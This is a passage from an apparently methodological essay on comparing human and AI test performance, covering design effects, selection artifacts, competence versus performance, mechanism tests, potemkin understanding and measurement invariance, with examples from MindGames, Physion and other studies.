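All these figures assume that the answers are independent. In MindGames they weren't, since people played up to five games each and differed greatly in how often they won. Five games by one person who always wins tell us less about people in general than one game by each of five people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of answers by the *design effect*,

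1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of games per person and ρ is the correlation between two games by the same person. If ρ is 0, a person's results are unrelated to one another. If it is 1, everybody either always wins or always loses, and four of their five games are wasted. The table shows the requirements for each condition if everybody plays five games in one condition.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Games needed | People needed |
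|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 605 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 847 | 170 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 1,331 | 267 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1,815 | 363 |

Repeated games can still save money. If the correlation between games by the same person is 0.3, the study needs 267 people playing five games each instead of 605 people playing one. But the analysis should not treat each game as if it came from a different person.

Moore and colleagues' statistical model allowed for differences between scenarios but not between people, which probably makes their human results look more certain than they are. If ρ were 0.3 and each person played an average of 3.2 games, all in one condition, people's lead over o1-preview in HIDDEN would still be significant in a simple comparison of percentages, at about p = 0.03. The difference between the human scores in the two conditions would not be, at about p = 0.2.

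If each person plays both conditions, differences in general skill partly cancel out, because a strong player tends to do well in both. With the same correlation of 0.3 between conditions, about 425 people each playing one game of each kind would be enough, compared with 1,210 people playing one game each. The smaller sample is enough only if practice in one condition doesn't distort performance in the other.

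### Two differences in opposite directions

To establish an order reversal, a study must show that people do significantly better in one condition and the model does significantly better in the other. A significant interaction is not enough. In MindGames, the interaction was highly significant (z = 9.50) because o1-preview did far better in REVEALED, but the difference for people could have been due to chance.

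A lead reversal also needs two significant differences, but between people and the model within each condition. MindGames meets this standard.

Requiring two results makes a false claim less likely, so neither test needs a stricter threshold, but it also makes a real reversal easier to miss. If each test has 80% power and the two are independent, both will succeed only 64% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting both effects, each test needs about 89% power, which raises the requirement in the MindGames example from 605 games to about 790. The number of human games is usually the limit, because a model can play thousands more at little cost.

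### Many runs of one model

If o1-preview plays 10,000 games, the researchers will know its success rate very accurately but will have learned nothing new about DeepSeek-R1. A sample of 124 people can support a claim about the population they came from, whereas repeated games by one model support a claim only about that model with those settings.

In the video study, Li, Zheng and colleagues tested three models and trained eight classifiers for each, starting from different random numbers. The eight V-JEPA 2 classifiers varied little and averaged 75.6% on the linking scenes, compared with 63.8% for people. VideoMAEv2 also beat people, at 72.7%, but DINOv2 did worse than people, at 60.7%. Training more classifiers for V-JEPA 2 would not have revealed that exception.

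Comparing the spread of the eight classifiers with the spread among people is misleading, because the classifiers are repeated versions of one model, not different models. Li, Zheng and colleagues make this comparison when they report that people varied two to three times as much. A study that makes a claim about models in general needs to test several, preferably from different developers, and should report how many show the reversal. Models that share training data or descend from the same earlier model are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

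Five runs of SimpleBench produce 1,065 answers from each model, but they cover only 213 questions. Repeating the test reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but the result still depends on whether the chosen questions happen to suit that model.

### How selecting hard questions can create a reversal

Li, Zheng and colleagues also looked at the videos that most people got wrong. People averaged 30.7% on these videos and V-JEPA 2 scored 50.4%. Guessing would also score about 50%, so the model's 20-point lead doesn't show that it is better than people at the hardest physics problems.

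A comparison of this kind can produce a lead reversal even when nobody knows anything. Suppose five people and a model all guess on a test with two possible answers:

1. On about half the questions, at most two of the five people are right. The researcher calls these questions hard.
2. Of the 16 equally likely ways this can happen, one has nobody right, five have one person right and ten have two. The average is 25/16 = 1.56 people out of five, so people score 31% on the hard questions.
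3. By the same reasoning, people score 69% on the remaining questions, which the researcher calls easy.
4. The model's guesses had no part in the selection, so it scores about 50% on both sets.

People appear to lead by 19 points on the easy questions and trail by 19 on the hard ones. The whole pattern comes from using the same answers to sort the questions and to score the people.

To avoid a false reversal, researchers can use half of the data to sort questions into easy and hard and the other half to score performance. If five people's guesses decide which questions are hard, five other people who are also guessing will score about 50% on both the easy and the hard set, and the reversal will disappear. Questions chosen because a model failed them also need fresh runs of the model before its score is compared with people's.

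People do tend to misjudge the hard Physion videos. Luck probably explains little of the result, because each video had about 100 human answers. If the researchers sorted the videos using 50 people's answers and calculated the average from the other 50 people's answers, the human average on the hard videos would probably rise by only a point or two.

The remaining problem is how "hard" is defined. If the hard videos are those that people get right less than half the time, people must score below 50% on them, but the selection doesn't limit the model's score. If the researchers had selected the videos that V-JEPA 2 got wrong, people would probably have led by a wide margin. Li, Zheng and colleagues therefore interpret the gap as a sign that people and the model find different videos hard, not that the model understands physics better. Across all the videos, the correlation between human and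 model difficulty was only 0.38.

To turn this into a test of a reversal, researchers would need to identify the misleading videos by a property other than people's answers, such as the number of collisions before the outcome. They could use 600 of the videos to find a property that seems to hurt people and help the model, then check whether it has the same effects in the other 600. This split protects against a property that fits the first 600 videos only by chance, which splitting the people would not do.

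Benchmark makers often favor questions that are hard for models. SimpleBench's questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time, and Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions for *Humanity's First Exam* partly for the surprise of seeing a leading model fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the selection itself creates part of any human lead. The test is fairer for a model that was not used in the selection, although that model may share weaknesses with those that were.

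### Keeping every answer

Researchers can split the data in these ways only if they keep each person's answer to each question, along with the condition and the order in which the person saw the questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that benchmark makers should routinely publish models' answers to individual questions. Their archive contains 10 million responses to 155,000 questions. Researchers can use such records to find faulty questions, which they can't identify from a total score. To study reversals, they need the human answers in the same form, with names and other identifying details removed.

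The video study relied on Physion's individual human answers because Li, Zheng and colleagues collected no new human data. They also tested V-JEPA 2 on Physion++, a related set of videos in which the outcome depends on hidden properties such as weight, friction or deformability (how easily an object changes shape). They report that the deformability condition "reverses the apparent ranking between model and human performance". This describes a lead reversal, not an order reversal. The paper's main text gives no scores for this condition, so the size and reliability of the reversal are hard to judge.

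Across all of Physion++, the model scored 70.4% and disagreed with the majority of people on 50.1% of the videos, compared with 27.0% on Physion under the same procedure. But disagreement would also be about 50% if either the model or people were guessing between two answers. Separate human and model scores for each hidden property would show whether people were performing at chance. If they were, the reversal might be weak evidence of how they reason.

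Step-by-step records of what people did can be even more informative. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* provides replays of people playing a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. All 10 people who tried one game solved it, but only 6 of 12 solved another. In a third game, 2 of 11 people never got past the second level, while most of the others finished. ARC Prize suggests that the main obstacle was learning how the game worked, which a completion rate alone would not have shown.

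## Testing whether a reversal comes from a different mechanism

Suppose a study has confirmed the order reversal on the bus test. People score 80% with the map and 60% with the list, while the model scores 50% with the map and 75% with the list, and both differences reappear with new towns and new participants. By the shared-difficulty argument, no single ranking of difficulty can hold for both groups. But people and the model may still plan routes in the same way and have trouble at some other point in the task.

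### Six possible causes

An order reversal consists of two differences, and each may have its own cause. People may do worse with the list than with the map because they tire of long text, while the model may do worse with the map because it can't read small labels. Removing either difference ends the reversal, so researchers need to examine the cause of the human difference as well as the model's.

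| Possible cause | Example on the bus test | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal task demands | The map also requires reading small labels | Print the labels larger for everybody | The model gains much more than people do |
| Input format | The model gets a shrunken image, while people see the full-size map | Give both groups the same resolution | The model's difficulty with maps disappears |
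| Exposure in training | The model has read many timetables but seen few route maps | Train a copy of the model on maps of other towns | The copy does well on maps of new towns |
| Effort or motivation | People skim long lists | Pay for correct answers and allow more time | People's scores with lists catch up |
| A default habit | With maps, the model counts stops instead of changes | Add one sentence telling it to count changes | Its score rises at once |
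| A different way of computing the answer | People trace lines by eye, while the model compares sets of stops | Add line crossings, which matter only to somebody who traces lines | Only people make more errors |

If the predicted result doesn't appear, the cause becomes less likely, but how much less depends on the test. A model that still scores 50% with large, clear labels probably doesn't have a problem with small print. A failed attempt to train the model on maps is weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short.

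The causes can also overlap. Exposure in training may have led to the habit or different method that now produces the difference. Researchers need positive evidence for a different method, because ruling out the other five explanations leaves open the possibility of one they haven't considered.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what somebody does on a test. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected this distinction.

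Research on infants suggests that someone can fail at a task despite having the relevant knowledge. Babies may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, rather than because they don't know that objects fall. When they watch a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer than at an object resting on something, as if surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but not the grammar, which made it harder to attribute chimpanzees' failure to learn language to their vocal tracts.

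"Underlying ability" is a vague phrase when applied to a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. On the bus test, the model might be as competent as people at planning routes from maps and still score only 50%. Suppose it can read the labels on a fraction r of the maps, answers 80% of those questions correctly, and guesses among the four options on the rest. Its score is then

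0.8r + 0.25(1 − r).

This equals 50% when r is about 0.45. If the model's only problem is trouble reading the labels, readable labels should raise its score to 80%. Its profile would then be 80–75, with no order reversal.

Earlier research on nested sentences had a problem of this kind. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

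Researchers can excuse any failure by claiming that a person or model has the competence and blaming some obstacle for hiding it. They therefore need to name the obstacle, remove it, and explain why it isn't part of the ability being tested. Reading labels is clearly separate from planning a route, but other cases are harder to settle.

One of these is a dispute about analogy puzzles, such as what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. Lewis and Mitchell found that people could still solve such puzzles about as well when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, while GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the alphabet. Printing each letter's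 position beside it would test whether counting is the obstacle. If the models then did well, it was, but that would not settle whether finding positions in an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy.

### Task demands and weaker models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether extra demands hurt weaker models more. They compared an easier and a harder way of measuring the same ability in 13 models from 2023 and early 2024, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

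The harder test of grammar showed a model two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked it to answer 1 or 2. The easier test asked no question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, based on its probabilities for each word. A similar pair of tests covered predicting the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, the harder test required the model to write the answer, while the easier test compared the probabilities it assigned to given options.

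Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods in log-odds for every ability except word prediction, where they compared log probabilities. For example, a small model that scored 80% by the easier method and 50% by the harder one would have a gap of 1.39, while a large model that scored 90% and 80% would have a gap of 0.81.

The gap shrank significantly as models got larger for number patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for trick questions. It also shrank during the training of OLMo 7B on both abilities that Hu and Frank tracked. The gaps for the Pythia models, however, stayed fairly flat. On the explicit grammar question, the Pythia and OLMo models were close to guessing at every size, so there was little room for a trend.

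This gap depends on the choice of scale, as does any gap that narrows without reversing. Hu and Frank also compared models only with other models, so their results make it plausible that task demands distort comparisons with people but do not show by how much. None of the 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, and current models rarely have trouble answering "1" or "2". Unequal demands could still cause reversals in 2026, but the relevant demands are more likely to be ones like reading coordinates off a picture.

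### Removing a limit or imposing one

The most direct way to test a suspected limit is to remove it from the group that has it or impose it on the group that doesn't. Firestone describes examples of both from research on image recognition.

Changes too small for people to notice can make a neural network classify a picture of a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would fool networks whose images first passed through a model of the human retina. The altered cats had features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them only briefly tended to call them dogs. At least part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye.

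Another experiment gave people the same restriction as the networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of noise as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which no person would do if asked to describe the picture. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and networks on different materials. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly once the piece shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on pieces that researchers had chosen by testing people. When another group chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

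An intervention can also change a network's training. Most networks of the time answered "elephant" when shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, these networks answered "cat". The design of the networks had already allowed them to use shape, but their earlier training had not required it.

To test whether a reversal comes from a difference in effort, researchers can vary how much a model computes before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations a chosen number of times. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who needed larger jars for some glow sticks because "the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". In a reversal covered earlier, GPT-5's order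 of difficulty for two types of garden-path sentence came to match the human order when it reasoned for longer. With human participants, researchers can offer more time or better pay.

To explain a reversal, researchers should make the same change for both groups in both conditions. Suppose larger labels raise the model's score with maps from 50% to 78% and people's from 80% to 83%, but change neither group's score with lists. Small labels then explain why the model found maps harder. If only the model gets the larger labels, researchers can't tell whether people would have gained as much. The MindGames variants have this weakness, since only models played them.

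A change can also have unintended effects. For example, large labels might make the map less crowded. The dual-task experiment included a condition with the same jumbled text but no sums to solve, to guard against this kind of problem.

Some differences between people and models remain after these checks. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on such problems, and all stayed at or near chance. People learned one of the problems from six examples, but the best network failed to learn it from a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so the usual explanations for such a gap didn't apply.

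Even this result did not establish that all networks without feedback connections lack a mechanism the task requires. The nine networks that failed processed images in one direction only, and the absence of feedback seemed to explain their failure. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, then found evidence that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning. Even if feedback is sufficient for the task, other mechanisms may also work.

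### Control conditions

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has proposed six principles for testing unfamiliar minds, drawn from research on animals and babies. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, she suggests that the most important may be to doubt one's own explanation and design control experiments to test the alternatives.

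The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The horse could answer even when its trainer was absent, so the trainer wasn't cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

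Pfungst's controls left the arithmetic unchanged and removed another way of getting the answer. On the bus test, researchers could erase the lines from the map and leave the stops and labels. A model that still scores 50% can't be following the lines, so its score with the complete map is poor evidence about how it reads routes. It may be guessing that stops close together share a bus.

A control can miss the relevant detail, though. In a 2007 experiment, infants saw one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then reached for the helper. The researchers had checked that infants didn't just prefer upward movement. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the other puppet. The original team disputed this explanation in 2015, and in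 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for helpers. Researchers had argued for years about the cause of an effect that may not exist, which is a good reason to repeat a reversal on a large sample before trying to explain it.

Mitchell also recommends varying the questions, looking at mechanisms, separating performance from competence, and studying errors. Mitchell's remaining principle is to avoid projecting human qualities onto animals and machines. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite danger of dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in a recognisably human form.

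### What errors can reveal

Two groups can fail on the same questions for different reasons, and their wrong answers may show this when their scores don't. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared how a deliberately damaged model and 88 people with post-stroke aphasia, a language disorder, named the same 175 pictures.

The model was LLaVA 1.6, which accepts images and has about 13 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues added random noise to its internal weights, in varying amounts and places, and collected about 37 million answers. For each type of response, they then calculated whether the patients and the model gave it on the same pictures. The invented answers in the table are for a picture of a cat.

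| Response | Example | Rank correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning | dog | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound | rat | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | chair | 0.44 |
| Nonword that resembles the target | cag | 0.35 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Real word related only in sound | mat | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the target | blon | 0.08 |

Patients and the damaged model tended to find the same pictures hard. The correlation for correct answers was 0.498, compared with only 0.134 without the damage. The two lowest correlations were not significantly different from zero. Yang and colleagues had predicted this from the model's design. A person who names a picture has to choose a word and then assemble its sounds, and damage to the second stage can turn "cat" into "mat". LLaVA produces pieces of written text and has no stage that handles sounds.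 Apart from failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type of error never matched the model's.

The patients and the model produced resembling nonwords for many of the same pictures, but Yang and colleagues think the causes were different. They suggest that the patients had trouble assembling the sounds of a complex word, while the model had trouble choosing the word.

The evidence is stronger for the overall contrast than for each row of the table. The confidence intervals of the correlations for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) and for real words related only in sound (−0.04 to 0.26) overlap, so these two correlations may not differ by much. When Yang and colleagues damaged one layer of the model at a time, the correlation for the sound-related words reached 0.27 at one of the 40 layers, although the highest of 40 values will partly reflect chance. They propose a better test, which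 is to add a component trained on speech sounds. If their explanation is right, the model should then start making sound-based errors on the same pictures as patients.

People and models can also explain their answers. In ConceptARC, models sometimes produced the right grid using an unintended rule, which their scores alone could not show. Mitchell argues that the rules the models stated were faithful because they almost always fitted the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. This makes the stated rules useful evidence, but a model could also produce a grid some other way and then find a rule that fits it, just as people can when they explain their choices.

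### The case for a shared mechanism

Researchers can examine and change a model's internal workings, which they can rarely do with people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used this ability in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* to argue that people and models reason about everyday events in much the same way.

In one study, 142 people and 46 models answered short problems with two possible answers. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north. People did better when a distant city such as Chicago replaced the painting, although the logic is identical. In another problem, some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Of the people asked, 79% answered that the coffee gets colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, under 1% answered that it gets colder.

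People averaged 71% and Gemma 4 12B, the model that resembled them most, averaged 61%. Their scores correlated at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a problem again, and defended them in writing, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked at Gemma's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words. They replaced a head's activity on one problem with its activity on a slightly different problem and measured the effect on the answer. Some heads had more effect when the logic changed, such as from north to south, and others when only the content changed, such as from a painting to a mountain. The model quickly became less like people when they switched off the content-sensitive heads. Switching off the logic-sensitive heads reduced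 the resemblance less than switching off random heads. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on *pattern matching*, in which the whole situation, including irrelevant details, prompts an answer.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scores, because the intervention shows what the model's resemblance to people depends on. But it is still evidence about the model, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't inspect human representations directly. They also acknowledge that people may be able to reason abstractly about these problems when they stop to think. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so general damage could explain part of the lost resemblance.

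Another explanation fits some of the human errors. Stew normally cooks on a stove, and people expect a speaker who mentions a stove to have a reason, so they may conclude that the stew is being heated even though the text puts it on the table. A model trained on human writing could learn the same expectation. To separate this explanation from pattern matching, researchers could tell both people and models that some details are irrelevant and see whether the errors remain.

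The resemblance was also weaker for the best models. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored 90% and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored 87%, largely by avoiding mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine how these two models work internally, so the case for a shared mechanism applies mainly to weaker models.

### Does different behaviour imply a different mechanism?

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, reach the opposite conclusion about shopping decisions. They tested a theory that people first decide what kind of purchase they are making, then weigh price and quality accordingly. For example, a shopper may treat jam as a luxury in a farm shop and care more about quality, but treat it as a staple in a convenience store and care more about price.

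The 12 models shifted their choices as the theory predicts for people. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a routine purchase. To see whether the models also weighed price and quality differently, Sun and colleagues varied both slightly and measured how strongly ten of the models responded. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt, compared with the 25% expected if the direction of each change were random.

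Sun and colleagues state as a general rule that "divergences between LLM and human behavior do imply distinct underlying mechanisms", whereas similar behaviour does not imply shared ones. The claim about similarity is well supported. Yang and colleagues' patients and damaged model produced nonwords on the same pictures, apparently for different reasons, and Clever Hans, a horse that could not add, gave the same answers as somebody who could. Similarity is still some evidence of a shared mechanism if it extends to odd mistakes that other mechanisms would be unlikely to produce, as Studdiford and Lupyan argue.

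Two systems can show a reversal even when they share the same mechanism. Firestone makes the general point that "different behaviors can arise from similar underlying processes". Suppose two computers run the same route-planning program, but one receives clear maps and lists full of typing errors, while the other receives blurred maps and clean lists. The first will do better with maps and the second with lists. Different limits on the same mechanism can also produce a reversal. Plaut's network had a single mechanism for reading words, but damaging different connections produced opposite profiles.

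Sun and colleagues' results contain a possible example. When a prompt told four Qwen 3 models to focus either on how a product would improve their experience or on the practical trade-offs, all four adjusted their weights as the theory predicts for people, but only if they could reason before answering. The rule would imply that the same model has one mechanism with reasoning and another without it. That may be fair, since reasoning adds many steps, but it depends heavily on what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism includes everything from the eye or the image file to the final answer, then any difference in behaviour between people and models implies a different mechanism, though the difference in mechanism might be only blurred print.

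A narrower version of the rule is sound. If a proposed mechanism must produce a certain pattern under given conditions, and a model doesn't show that pattern under them, the model isn't using that mechanism in that way. To apply it, researchers must rule out differences in input, limits and instructions. The shopping study had no matched human experiment and took its predictions from the theory and earlier research with people. It gives good reason to doubt that these models change their weights as the theory describes, but people who saw the same prompts might not have fitted the theory either.

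Finding a different mechanism would not prove that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers by a general method that people don't use. The model can still add if its method works on new numbers.

### A procedure for deciding

1. Repeat the reversal with new questions and new people. If it disappears, there is nothing to explain.
2. Give both groups the same instructions, practice, answer format and quality of input, and enough time or reasoning to do their best. Then measure all four scores again.
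3. If the reversal remains, write down the suspected limits and habits on each side, and what each one predicts.
4. Remove or impose one limit at a time, for both groups and in both conditions. Include a control that changes the materials in a similar way but leaves the limit in place.
5. If one change ends the reversal and its control does not, attribute the reversal to that limit or habit.
6. If no change ends it, propose a specific difference in method and predict which new questions each group will get wrong, and how.
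7. If the errors fit, alter the part of the model that the proposed method depends on and check that its profile changes as predicted. For people, look for separate evidence, such as eye movements or response times.

If a reversal passes the last two steps, it is good evidence that the models tested use a different mechanism for that task. If it gets only as far as step 5, the cause is a limit or a habit, which a new version of the model may not have.

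## What a human-like test score means when profiles differ

Most people who rely on a test score never learn what mechanism produced it. Employers and universities use the score to predict how someone will do at things the test left out, and a reversed profile can make that prediction unreliable, whatever caused the reversal.

### Why a short exam works for people

The bus company's map test covers 100 invented towns, but the company uses it to predict how well people will do over years of work with real timetables. This works because people who do well on a test also tend to do well on related questions that the test leaves out.

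Suppose applicants average 80% with maps and 60% with lists, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. The best prediction of somebody's list score is then

60 + 0.7 × (map score − 80).

An applicant who scores 90% with maps should get about 67% with lists, and 95% of such applicants will get between 53% and 81%. The model that scored 90% with maps got 30% with lists, more than five standard deviations below the prediction.

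The correlation of 0.7 holds for applicants, who mostly learned to read maps and timetables in the same years and for the same purpose. It may not hold for a test-taker with a different history, even on the same questions. The company could work out a separate formula for models, but it would need results from many models in both conditions.

The model's 90% is still a good guide to how it will do with new maps of the same kind. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. Using the model's score on maps to predict its score on lists requires further evidence.

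### "Above human level" depends on the mix

In MindGames, Moore and colleagues found that o3 won 65% of games when the screen showed what the target knew and wanted (REVEALED) and 6% when the persuader had to ask (HIDDEN). People won 22% and 29%. Anybody who wants a single score has to decide how much each condition counts. If REVEALED has a share w of the weight, the averages are

- o3: 65w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 59w
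- people: 22w + 29(1 − w) = 29 − 7w

They are equal when 66w = 23, so o3 leads once REVEALED has more than about 35% of the weight.

| Weight of REVEALED | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 29.0% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 27.6% |
| 35% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 25.5% |
| 80% | 53.2% | 23.4% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of games in each condition would put o3 ten points above people, and one with a fifth of its games in REVEALED would put it ten points below. Both would accurately reflect the same results. Because each score is based on about 200 games, the share of REVEALED games at which o3 and people would score the same could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 43%.

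Every lead reversal has such a crossing point, because each side is ahead when all the weight goes to the condition where it leads. Without a lead reversal, no choice of weights changes who is ahead.

Benchmark makers often set the weights unintentionally. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although there is no obvious reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence.

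Even a company that chose its weights carefully would have badly underestimated how often o3 persuades people if it had used the scores from the scripted target, because o3's disadvantage in HIDDEN disappeared with human targets.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues formalized the inference from exam results to understanding. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a rule that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct, but people get concepts wrong in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every haiku.

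A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. Suppose everybody believes one of three things about haiku: that the pattern is 5-7-5, that it is 5-8-5, or that any three short lines will do. Asking whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone set by itself, because only people with the correct interpretation will answer no. But a model that answered no about every poem would also pass. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend, for a model's answering the keystone questions correctly without having the correct interpretation.

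They show that keystone questions are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A question about haiku would still work if models misunderstood haiku in ways that people don't, as long as every such misunderstanding led to a wrong answer. Unusual mistakes therefore discredit an exam only if models make them after passing it.

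The first of the paper's two procedures tests for such cases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models then used each concept by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme.

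The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The *potemkin rate* is based on how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

Of these three numbers, the one for classification is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 stand for chance. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, compared with 40% on each of the other tasks. Doubling is a reasonable correction for guessing, but a reader could mistake 0.55 for the share of questions the models got wrong. The version in the conference proceedings also gives an overall figure of 0.44 for classification, although the seven models listed above it average 0.55.

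The assumption about people is easier to challenge than the arithmetic. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If this is true of people generally, a definition is not a keystone for them either, and the gap between defining a concept and using it is not unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by simulating longer keystone sets, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed these were only slightly more likely to get the next ten questions right. But a test-taker who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, so the result does not distinguish a lack of understanding from occasional slips.

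People might also find the tasks hard. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that somebody who understood the concept would not make, and the rhyme for "out" is convincing. Other tasks are less clear. An economist could make a mistake when writing a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing), sometimes with the added rule that every number must be different. Results also varied widely by subject. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none on psychological biases.

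The test can't establish a reversal because no group of people took it, but there may well be one. Many people who can finish a rhyme would struggle to define an ABAB scheme, while the models were better at defining such concepts than at using them.

The second procedure needs no human markers. When a model answers an MMLU question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades all these answers in fresh conversations. Each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The reported rate of 0.62 is again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model marks its own mistake as correct.

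Some unexpected grades could have other causes, though. The model may have written an ambiguous question, or failed to plant an error when told to. In a separate consistency check, models produced examples of a concept and later judged whether they were examples of it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, yet o3-mini had the higher potemkin rate under the second procedure (0.66 against 0.46). The second procedure evidently measures something besides confused concepts.

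### Whether a test measures the same thing

Psychologists have a more general way to ask whether a score means the same in two groups. A test has *measurement invariance* if test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the usual model, the score on item i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the level of the trait, αᵢ is the average score at ξ = 0, and εᵢ is noise. The *loading* λᵢ is the number of points that one more unit of the trait adds. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, researchers estimate these numbers for each group and test whether they differ. If the loadings match but the αᵢ do not, a high score still indicates more of the trait within each group, but the groups' averages are not comparable.

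An order reversal can occur even when measurement invariance holds. Suppose people and models with ability ξ score an average of 50 + 30ξ percent with maps and 60 + 10ξ percent with lists. People with ξ = 1 score 80% with maps and 70% with lists, while a model with ξ = 0 scores 50% with maps and 60% with lists. No single ranking of difficulty applies to both, but the test measures the same ability in the same way, and a person with ξ = 0 would have the same profile as the model. Researchers can check for this kind of reversal by testing whether the weakest people also do better with lists.

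If both loadings are positive, the side with more ability would lead in both conditions, so the lead can't reverse this way. The MindGames scores therefore rule out that REVEALED and HIDDEN measure a single ability in the same way in people and o3. The conditions could still measure two abilities, such as getting information and using it, and invariance might hold for each.

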